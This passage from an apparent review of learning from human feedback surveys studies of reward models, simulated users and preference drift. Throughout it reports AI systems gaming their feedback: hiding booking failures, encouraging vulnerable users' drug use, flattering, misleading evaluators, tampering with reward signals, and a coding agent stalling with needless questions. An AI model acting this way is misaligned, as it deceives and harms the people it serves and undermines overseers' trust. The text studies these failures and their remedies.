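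Liang and colleagues also prove that corrections are necessary. If the user changes her mind K times and her requests are otherwise clear, an agent that updates after its first mistake following each change makes at most about K mistakes, while an agent that never accepts corrections makes mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks. Over 1,000 tasks with three changes of mind, the first agent could make three mistakes and the second several hundred.

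The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action and that the agent accepts it immediately. This agent needs only one contrary answer to doubt its view of the owner's wishes, whereas the robot in the assistance game needed 100. A single careless correction can therefore erase a correct note.

Real users are also less clear than this. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built simulated users whose first request leaves something out or gets it wrong. These users may also change their goal without announcing it, sometimes because a question from the agent made them reconsider. Their patience is limited. Every question uses some of it and a rejected proposal uses more, until the agent has to act on what it knows. The researchers compared an agent that never asks with ten methods that do:

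| Percentage of tasks completed | Online shop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Best method that asks | 58.0 | 71.6 | 59.5 |
| Never asks, when the goal changed | 45.9 | 33.3 | 28.7 |
| Best method that asks, when the goal changed | 53.3 | 61.9 | 40.8 |

The best of ten methods will look good partly by luck, especially in the airline tasks, where results varied by several points between runs. Even so, nearly all the methods did better than never asking questions. The exception completed only 45.6 per cent of the online shop tasks, so using questions poorly can be worse than asking none.

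Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 real sessions with a commercial agent. In 23.7 per cent of the sessions on which two judges agreed, the request did not fully match what the user wanted.

### Matching the remedy to the shift

These experiments used different tasks and scores, so we can't use their results to rank the remedies, but they do show which problem each remedy addresses. An ensemble and a KL penalty both discourage the robot from unfamiliar behaviour, but neither can detect that the owner's wishes have changed. If five reward models are trained on the owner's answers from May, in October all five will still give a high score to putting cups in the sink, even if the owner now wants them somewhere else. Asking before acting helps only if the robot is uncertain about what the owner wants.

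Continued feedback helps with both kinds of shift, but they call for opposite treatment of old answers. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every comparison from every round, which makes sense because their gold model's preferences were fixed. When a person's preferences change, old answers can mislead the reward model. Suppose the owner chose the sink over a spot on the counter 1,000 times, then put a new dishwasher in that spot and has chosen it 100 times since. A reward model fitted to all her answers will still give the sink a 91 per cent chance of being her choice.

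Throwing away all the old answers would solve that, but she would have to teach the robot again about noise, guests and the cat. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, reward models that learned only from the latest round trained worse agents than models that learned from every round. It would be better to discard only the answers about where cups go. Liang and colleagues' agent can do this easily, because it rewrites one note at a time. In a neural network, the same preference is spread over millions of parameters, and a designer would first have to work out which old comparisons the dishwasher has made obsolete.

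### What a simulated teacher leaves out

A gold model scores by the same standard throughout, whereas people get tired, and Yu and colleagues' participants changed their standards within half an hour. Researchers can add random errors, but these don't reproduce errors in a consistent direction, like those Ibarz and colleagues' annotators made. The gold model and the reward models that learn from it are also the same kind of neural network, so they may resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Gao and colleagues mention this as a reason their results might not carry over to human teachers.

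Simulated users have improved quickly. According to *AcCoRD* (2026), earlier tests of interactive agents kept the user's preferences fixed throughout a task. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), each simulated user's preferences change over a series of tasks, and the agent has to infer them from scattered remarks. But the designer still writes down what each user wants, even if the agent can't see it.

People often haven't settled what they want. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a web-browsing agent changed their minds mid-task, had their own standards for what was good enough, and had preferences they didn't think to mention. The agent struggled to go back and adapt. It also filled gaps in their instructions with whatever assumption was easiest. When it looked up admission prices in Seattle, it assumed the user lived in Washington State for a museum that listed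 all its prices on one page. It didn't assume this for an aquarium that required ticking a box to claim residency.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out a further gap, between what a person chooses and what she wants. She may choose an answer that only appears to be what she wants, and over-optimisation can then widen the gap. This gap can't arise with a gold model, because whatever the model scores highly counts as good.

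## Experiments on feedback gaming

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early example of an agent gaming its feedback. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts on video. The hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

The agent won approval by placing its hand between the camera and the ball because a single camera hides depth. A hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it, so the evaluators approved of both. Blocking the view is also easier than gripping the ball. If an untrained agent blocks the view in nine attempts out of ten and grips the ball in one out of ten, blocking earns nine times as much approval. More clips from the same angle would only reinforce the mistake. OpenAI solved this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to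 help evaluators judge depth.

This is *feedback gaming*, in which an agent gets good feedback by deceiving, flattering or manipulating its teacher. The hand could exploit only what the camera hid, but an agent that talks to its teacher can also influence what she believes.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and used four kinds of conversation:

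| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user feels tempted to drink, gamble, steal and so on | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
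| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because the simulated users then had a good time | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers collected new conversations, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then used an algorithm called KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) to make the chatbot more likely to give replies like those rated thumbs-up and less likely to give replies like those rated thumbs-down. The next round started from the updated chatbot.

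At first, almost all the chatbot's replies were harmless, and nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. But the slightly more indulgent replies got better ratings, so each round started from a more indulgent chatbot than the last. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and kept getting more extreme. The same happened with another family of models, Gemma 2, including a version with 27 billion parameters.

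### When two users in a hundred are vulnerable

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population, in which most users gave low ratings when the chatbot encouraged a bad habit and a minority rewarded it. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described some as independent and others as easily led.

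Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. In one test of a chatbot trained with 10 per cent vulnerable users, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier asked whether a little would help him through the week. When his profile described him as too dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take some. When the researchers changed only the character traits in the profile, it warned him against a relapse and suggested other ways to cope.

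The chatbot could also learn to identify vulnerable users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In another run, the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour even faster. In a further version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20 per cent of those with the others.

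When the researchers asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It argued, for example, that the restaurant owner needed the drug to keep his job. Reading an agent's reasons is therefore a poor check on this kind of training, because the reasons can change along with the behaviour.

### Filters and safety tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training, had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

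The second was a filter: another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but it learned to talk users out of booking. The filter missed many of these subtler replies, even though its instructions explicitly classified hiding an error from the user as deception.

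Standard safety tests often missed the problem too. On public tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbots often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 per cent of users had been vulnerable, the scores did not change. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot kept encouraging vulnerable users. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour, so to detect it a designer would have to test the agent in the situations it was trained on.

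### What changes with a single teacher

A chatbot with many users has to work out whom it is talking to before it can exploit one of them, but an agent with only one teacher does not. The agent also gets no feedback from other people who would notice the manipulation.

Suppose many households share one robot policy, and the robot can't tell the owners apart. Hiding a cup behind the sofa earns +1 from owners who can't see it there and −1 from the rest. Taking it to the sink earns an average of 0.6 from every owner, because the robot sometimes drops it. If a fraction q of owners can't see behind the sofa, hiding a cup earns 2q − 1 on average, which is more than 0.6 only if q is above 0.8. So if at least a fifth of owners can see behind the sofa, their feedback protects the others. With only one owner, q is either 0 or 1, so hiding earns more whenever that owner can't see behind the sofa, and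 there is no feedback from other owners to offset it.

Williams and colleagues expect the effects to be worse if each user has a separately trained model. They didn't test this, and the scarcity of one person's feedback could slow these effects down. But one person can be vulnerable only some of the time, like the owner whose answers change when she comes home tired. The chatbot learned to pick out 2 per cent of users by their profiles, so a robot might learn to pick out her tired evenings. If she gives ten judgements a day and 2 per cent are careless, the robot gets about 73 careless ones a year. That is not many to learn from directly, but a reward model can generalise from them.

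### Whether the simulated users were too gullible

Williams and colleagues accept that most real users wouldn't give the feedback they simulated, such as thanking a therapist for recommending drugs. But they argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority, since 2 per cent was enough. They also list ordinary reasons for bad feedback: people like hearing that they are right, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and they can't see everything the software does.

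The last reason does not depend on gullibility. A traveller who can't see the booking tool fail has no reason to doubt a message that the booking went through. But the simulated conversation ended before she got to the airport, where a real traveller would find out and then give a very different rating next time. The experiments are therefore less convincing about lies that are quickly discovered than about advice whose harm appears late or never becomes obvious. They show that training produces gaming when feedback rewards it, but not how often real teachers would give such feedback.

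### Evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a language model's work on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

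The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot comparisons. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often the evaluators' verdicts were wrong, and how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct:

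| Task | Wrong verdicts, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. In the first row, they judged less accurately than a coin flip would have. They still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazy. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

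Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code, and in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* they report serious faults in the story task. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. The language model was given only the beginning, which lacked the answer in about 87 per cent of cases, so it could learn to be persuasive but hardly to be correct.

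They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and there was no sign of gaming. When they cut the story short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but it may not be the only reason for the original result. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

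The evaluators in the original study really were misled, but the study is weak evidence that ordinary training misleads people when the agent has a fair chance to do the task properly. Wen and colleagues' own check fits this reading. When they rewarded actual correctness, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. The robot hand was also in a position where the trick was easier than the task. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. (OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic ChatGPT update in April 2025.)

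### Learning to agree

Flattery is the easiest form of gaming for an agent with one teacher to learn, since it doesn't depend on a hidden camera angle or a failed booking. But agreement isn't always flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt.

One study analysed three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in two collections and 52 per cent in the third. This preference was often strongest where the user was right, so it doesn't show that people prefer flattery in general. Results varied where the user was mistaken. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points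 in one collection, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points in another, whose participants were recruited in five countries to study differences in values.

A weak preference can still have a large effect once an agent is trained on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this for training with a KL penalty. If two answers differ in predicted reward by a gap g, and the penalty has weight β, the best policy under this training is given by

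new odds = old odds × e^(g/β)

Suppose a teacher picks the agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time even when she is wrong. By the Bradley–Terry formula, g is then about 0.36. An agent that agreed with her mistakes 30 per cent of the time before training will do so 38 per cent of the time with β = 1, 73 per cent with β = 0.2 and 94 per cent with β = 0.1. Her taste for agreement is the same in all three cases, but the agent exaggerates it more when the designer chooses a smaller β.

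Some systems have a language model judge replies on the user's behalf, which can add pressure to agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". After 1,000 training steps, a small language model trained with such instructions wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent under instructions that favoured the opposite values. This small difference had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. These results are for 20 values that the researchers picked because they seemed likely to cause the problem. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

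An agent can also become more agreeable without any training, just by reading about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a mistaken or doubtful claim from a simulated user, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile raised the rate of wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points and a range of 0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect of the user's own profile shrank to about 4 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics separated it from the claim.

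*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, but finds no increase from user context in GPT 5.1, so personalisation doesn't have to cause flattery. Still, an assistant that keeps notes on its only user may start out leaning slightly towards her opinions, and if she approves of the result, training will strengthen that lean.

### Approving one action while the agent takes another

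Some remedies change how the agent collects or uses feedback instead of trying to catch bad behaviour. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have the agent draw two actions from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the teacher about the other, and learns only from her answer.

Suppose the cup robot can either tidy up or hold down its own green button. The owner would give tidying +1 and holding the button −1, but holding the button adds 5 to any feedback that arrives in the meantime. With ordinary feedback, tidying earns 1 and holding the button earns −1 + 5 = 4, so the robot learns to hold the button. Now suppose the robot asks for feedback on an action drawn separately from the one it takes, and holds the button half the time. Each answer is then inflated by 2.5 on average, whichever action it is about. Tidying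 gets 3.5 and holding the button gets 1.5, so the difference is still 2, as in the owner's own feedback. The inflation drops out of the average update for the same reason that an error shared by all actions does in COACH.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor stored the feedback, so the agent could change its own score by moving them:

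| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic, learns from approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Myopic, learns from approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed. Switching to myopic learning from approval produced most of the improvement. Asking about a separate action then reduced tampering to the level seen in an agent that had nothing to gain from it.

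The proof assumes that tampering inflates all answers equally, but flattery can inflate some more than others. If the robot persuades its owner that a room looks best with the cups out of sight, it raises her opinion of hiding cups in particular, and asking her about a separate action doesn't cancel that. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. The method also makes the teacher's job harder, since she has to judge actions she never sees carried out. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards made these judgments instead of a person, and the agents took about 100 million steps.

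### Shortening the agent's horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also train a myopic agent, but its reward for each step includes the teacher's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The teacher therefore does the looking ahead, as in TAMER, and the agent has no reason to set up a trick in one step that would earn reward in a later one.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. The MONA version received the same rewards, but the reward for the code did not influence how it wrote the tests. Its code scored lower than the ordinary version's on self-written tests, but higher on a separate set of thorough tests.

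A second test used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Each box pushed in earned a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.01. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push both boxes in, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, while the myopic agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added errors to the advice about future usefulness, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to push a box in, but over a range of horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

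MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its teacher doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest closer monitoring instead.

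MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as sycophancy. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the therapy and politics conversations consisted of a single reply, so a shorter horizon would not have changed those results.

### Waiting for the outcome

The teacher can counter one-step tricks by delaying her judgement until she knows the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer's true benefit was −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and between 0 and 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price.

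When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their true benefit fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. In another version of the training, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and customers gave a rating only after learning the outcome. Satisfaction and true benefit then rose together, and the assistant said that no television met the requirement. Liang and colleagues also report that this version gave better results for real participants in an online study.

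Farquhar and colleagues object to this remedy because it rewards outcomes. An agent that earns approval for how things turned out has a reason to arrange what the teacher will see. When they let approval depend on later events, multi-step gaming came back even with a myopic agent. Judging in advance protects against plans that manipulate the evidence, but not against promises that turn out to be false, which judging afterwards can catch. Waiting therefore suits a shopping assistant, which can't do much to a television after the sale, better than a household robot, which can move a cup before its owner comes to look.

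Delaying feedback also helps only if the delay is long enough for the harm to show. In Williams and colleagues' advice conversations, the users rated the chatbot after trying the harmful activity, and rated it highly because they had enjoyed it. An owner can check her sofa the same evening, but the harm from smoking takes decades to appear. For such cases, designers have to simulate the outcome, and the feedback is only as good as the simulation.

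## Records of agents in use

People who teach agents in everyday use have their own goals and may give feedback for months. But because those goals aren't assigned, it is harder to tell whether the agent did what its teacher wanted.

### Cobot's five months

One of the fullest records of an agent that learned separately from each person dates from 2000. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program connected to LambdaMOO, a text-only online world. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a virtual room that usually held 5 to 20 people. From 10 May to 10 October, it chose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could stay silent, raise a topic (four actions), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people to each other, or start a "roll call" (two actions). A roll call was a local word game in which someone announced a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica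 Lewinsky, and everyone who shared it joined in.

Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted verbs such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker feedback. It credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action and, in part, to earlier ones. This sometimes reinforced the wrong behavior, because Cobot also answered people's questions, and a user who rewarded a good answer was unknowingly rewarding Cobot's last unprompted action.

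Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate policy and had Cobot blend the policies of whoever was in the room. They expected a few enthusiasts to give most of the feedback and didn't want them to decide Cobot's behaviour for everyone. Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or about one in 20. Of these users, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 responded to 50 or more. One of the 15, User M, responded to 594, or about four a day.

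| | Feedback events | Favourite | Probability of the favourite | Entropy of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User M | 594 | Roll calls (two actions) | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| User S | 69 | Comments on the room (one action) | 0.38 | 1.93 |
| Choosing at random | – | – | 0.11 for each action | 2.20 |

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If the policy had split User M's 0.99 probability equally between the two kinds of roll call, the entropy would have been about 0.7, so the policy must have chosen one kind nearly every time. For most of the other users, the policy stayed close to random. They had given too little feedback for Cobot to detect a strong preference, and some may not have had one.

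Cobot also learned that some users' preferences depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when Cobot kept repeating them. User P followed Cobot to its own room to train it alone, and seemed to want different things there.

The policy Cobot learned for User M converged on the actions M's feedback favoured, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls whenever M was in the room. The evidence for this convergence is a comparison of the learned policy with M's average reward for each action over the whole period. That average would barely reflect a change in M's taste if one had occurred in September.

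Such a one-sided policy would also be risky for an agent with a single owner. Cobot acted about once every three and a half minutes. If it had followed M's policy alone, it would have tried something other than a roll call about once in every six hours that M was present. M could still have punished roll calls after tiring of them, but would have had almost no chance to reward an alternative. In LambdaMOO, Cobot blended M's policy with other people's, which kept some variety in its actions.

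### Why average reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell, although a rise is the usual sign of successful reinforcement learning. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so a feature that delighted them at first could later annoy them. The second is that once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake.

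The researchers have data for the second explanation. Users M and S both gave less feedback as the months passed, although Cobot had learned what they liked. The claim about changing tastes rests on the researchers' experience of LambdaMOO, and they admit that it is difficult to quantify. The total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike, also fell, so a simple switch from praise to punishment can't explain the decline. The decline doesn't show whether users were contented or bored, since either can lead them to stop giving feedback.

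Suppose that in May the cup robot's owner reacts to 40 actions out of 100, with 25 green presses and 15 red ones, for an average reward of 0.10 per action. By October the robot is nearly always right, and in 100 actions she presses green four times and never presses red. The average has dropped to 0.04 although the robot has improved. The share of green presses has risen from 63 to 100 per cent, but it would also be 100 per cent if she had stopped bothering to press red.

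Feedback can therefore still show the algorithm which action the user prefers even when its average is a poor measure of progress. Isbell and colleagues instead checked whether the policy ranked the actions as the user's rewards did, and whether Cobot's behaviour changed when that user arrived. Both checks test whether the policy follows the feedback, but neither involves asking User M what M wanted.

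Cobot also changed its users. It reported statistics on who interacted with whom, and *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes people competing to rise on its list of favourite playmates. Some of the social consequences were so severe that the researchers had to add controls. Cobot was not yet learning from rewards, so no learning objective had favoured this influence. An agent can therefore change what people around it want even when it has no incentive to influence them.

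### The GPT-4o update

With Cobot, reward fell while the policies came to fit their most active teachers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had the opposite result. Users reacted favourably in testing, but the model had become worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

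OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

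This can happen even if every change is small. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 10 points, and each of three changes moves the balance 4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 2 points after any two changes, but the flattering answer leads by 2 after all three. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report testing it by retraining the model with one change removed at a time.

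The update passed its automated tests, and users seemed to like the new model in a small trial (an A/B test). Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the favourable numbers. Those numbers included thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded, so the trial partly repeated the training signal instead of checking it.

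OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

All this feedback came from many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter account, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit them all. Users who hated flattery received the same model as those who rewarded it. The episode therefore gives no evidence of whether an agent trained by one person would drift, or how quickly.

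The lesson about testing still applies here. If approval is the training signal, more approval can't show that the training worked. An owner who judges her robot by how often she presses green repeats the mistake OpenAI made in its trial. She needs a check that her presses haven't shaped, such as counting the cups behind the sofa. She has no expert testers to warn her, but she can do what OpenAI did and restore an earlier version of the policy, if her robot keeps one.

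### A coding agent that avoided criticism

The company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in an A/B test, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. This feedback also came from many users, but the comparison with another version makes the improvement easier to interpret than Cobot's changing reward.

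Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The training system originally discarded any example containing an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. It edited less and less until the team noticed and changed the reward.

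Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to pull off with real users, because these users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for programmers, who find out when their code doesn't run, but less so for people seeking advice, some of whom liked the flattering GPT-4o. The trick with questions could also work on a single owner. If she punishes misplaced cups but never an unnecessary question, her robot can avoid red presses by asking about every cup and moving none.

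### Weights, memory and context

Personal agents can adapt to their user in three ways. Training can change the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its policy. The system can write notes about the user to a *memory* and later add the relevant ones to the model's input. The model can also respond to its *context*, which includes everything said so far in the current conversation. The weights stay the same when an agent adapts through memory or context.

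When something goes wrong, deleting a false note or starting a new conversation is much easier than removing one preference from the weights. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) mentions that ChatGPT's memory gives users explicit control over what it keeps and forgets.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on people's real conversations with ChatGPT. In one method, a model rewrote answers that users had asked to change, and training favoured the rewrite over the original answer. In a second method, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given a summary of the user's history picked the best and the worst. Ten raters, who judged 50 replies each, preferred the two trained models to the original model in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of comparisons.

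The conversations were fixed records, however, so the people in them never reacted to the trained model. The study therefore couldn't show how an agent and its user change each other over time. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from learning through live interaction, but they didn't test it.

The weights were trained on conversations from 1,268 users, while each individual's preferences went into the written summary. Training on a similar amount of data from only ten users gave worse results. Rewrites improved the model's score with simulated user judgements by 23.4 points when the researchers removed low-quality data, but by only 2.5 when they didn't. They list signals that conflict with common expectations as one kind of noise in such data. If an agent learns from only one person, a filter that removes unusual requests could also remove the preferences that distinguish that person from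 other users.

In these records, users with work to do asked for another attempt and indicated what to change in 26.5 per cent of messages, and expressed satisfaction in only 1.25 per cent. In the laboratory, by contrast, Sophie's teachers gave more praise than punishment. Like User M, most chatbot users apparently move on when they get what they want.

Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL updates an agent's weights from one user's replies, though its tests used simulated users. Combining simple votes on whether a reply had worked with written corrections let the agent adapt in 15 sessions per user, compared with 21.1 for votes alone and 29.4 for corrections alone. These figures measure how quickly the agent adapted, not how long the fit lasted. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison such an agent and that its weights might leak private information.

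Agents that learn through memory have had longer trials with real people. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes an always-on assistant in smart glasses. In the early days, participants mostly asked about the weather, the news and products. By the later weeks, they were asking for briefings that drew on their calendars, email and lab notes. One participant imported years of personal records and asked what they had been doing on the same day five years earlier. *VisionClaw* interprets this as a cycle in which use makes the agent more useful, which encourages more use. An agent tested in the first week and again in the sixth therefore faces different requests.

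In another trial, people used an emotional-support agent called PAIR for 14 days. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found no reliable change in how often they used it, but their messages became 4.3 per cent shorter each day. At that rate, a message on the last day would be about 44 per cent shorter than one on the first. The average rating of the agent's helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

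As with Cobot, people gave the agent less input though they seemed more satisfied. They may have written less because the agent already had information about their circumstances, or because they had learned what kind of message produced a useful reply, which would mean that they did some of the adapting themselves.

**Responding to context.** *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* comes closer to isolating the agent's side. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, 90 on average, in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave five models ten stories about personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation, or with a short memory profile distilled from it. The table shows how often the models failed to suggest any wrongdoing,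 and how many percentage points each kind of context added:

| Model | No context | Added by the conversation | Added by the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Nobody had trained these models on the students' approval, so feedback can't explain the increase. For three of the models, a short profile raised the rate more than the whole conversation it came from. The researchers suspect this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalise. Some of the effect wasn't personal, since unrelated, machine-written conversations also raised the rate, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

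The study also asked the students how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the models the conversation brought the explanations closer to those views only when the model could infer them correctly. An agent has to know its user fairly well before it can mirror her opinions, and a personal agent has plenty of time to learn them.

### Drift over long interactions

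Some of the 2026 work on drift is argument, such as *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction*, which illustrates its framework with an imagined scene. A tired user says repeatedly that she doesn't want to write a report that night. Earlier conversations revealed that she fears losing her job, so the assistant treats each refusal as a reason to find a better way of persuading her. She gives in, finishes the report and trusts the assistant more.

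According to the framework, the assistant's earlier conclusions remain in the conversation and become premises for its next ones, so its replies depend less and less on what the user has just said. The scene is plausible but hypothetical. A researcher could test the mechanism by keeping the final message the same, varying the earlier conversation, and measuring how closely the reply follows that message.

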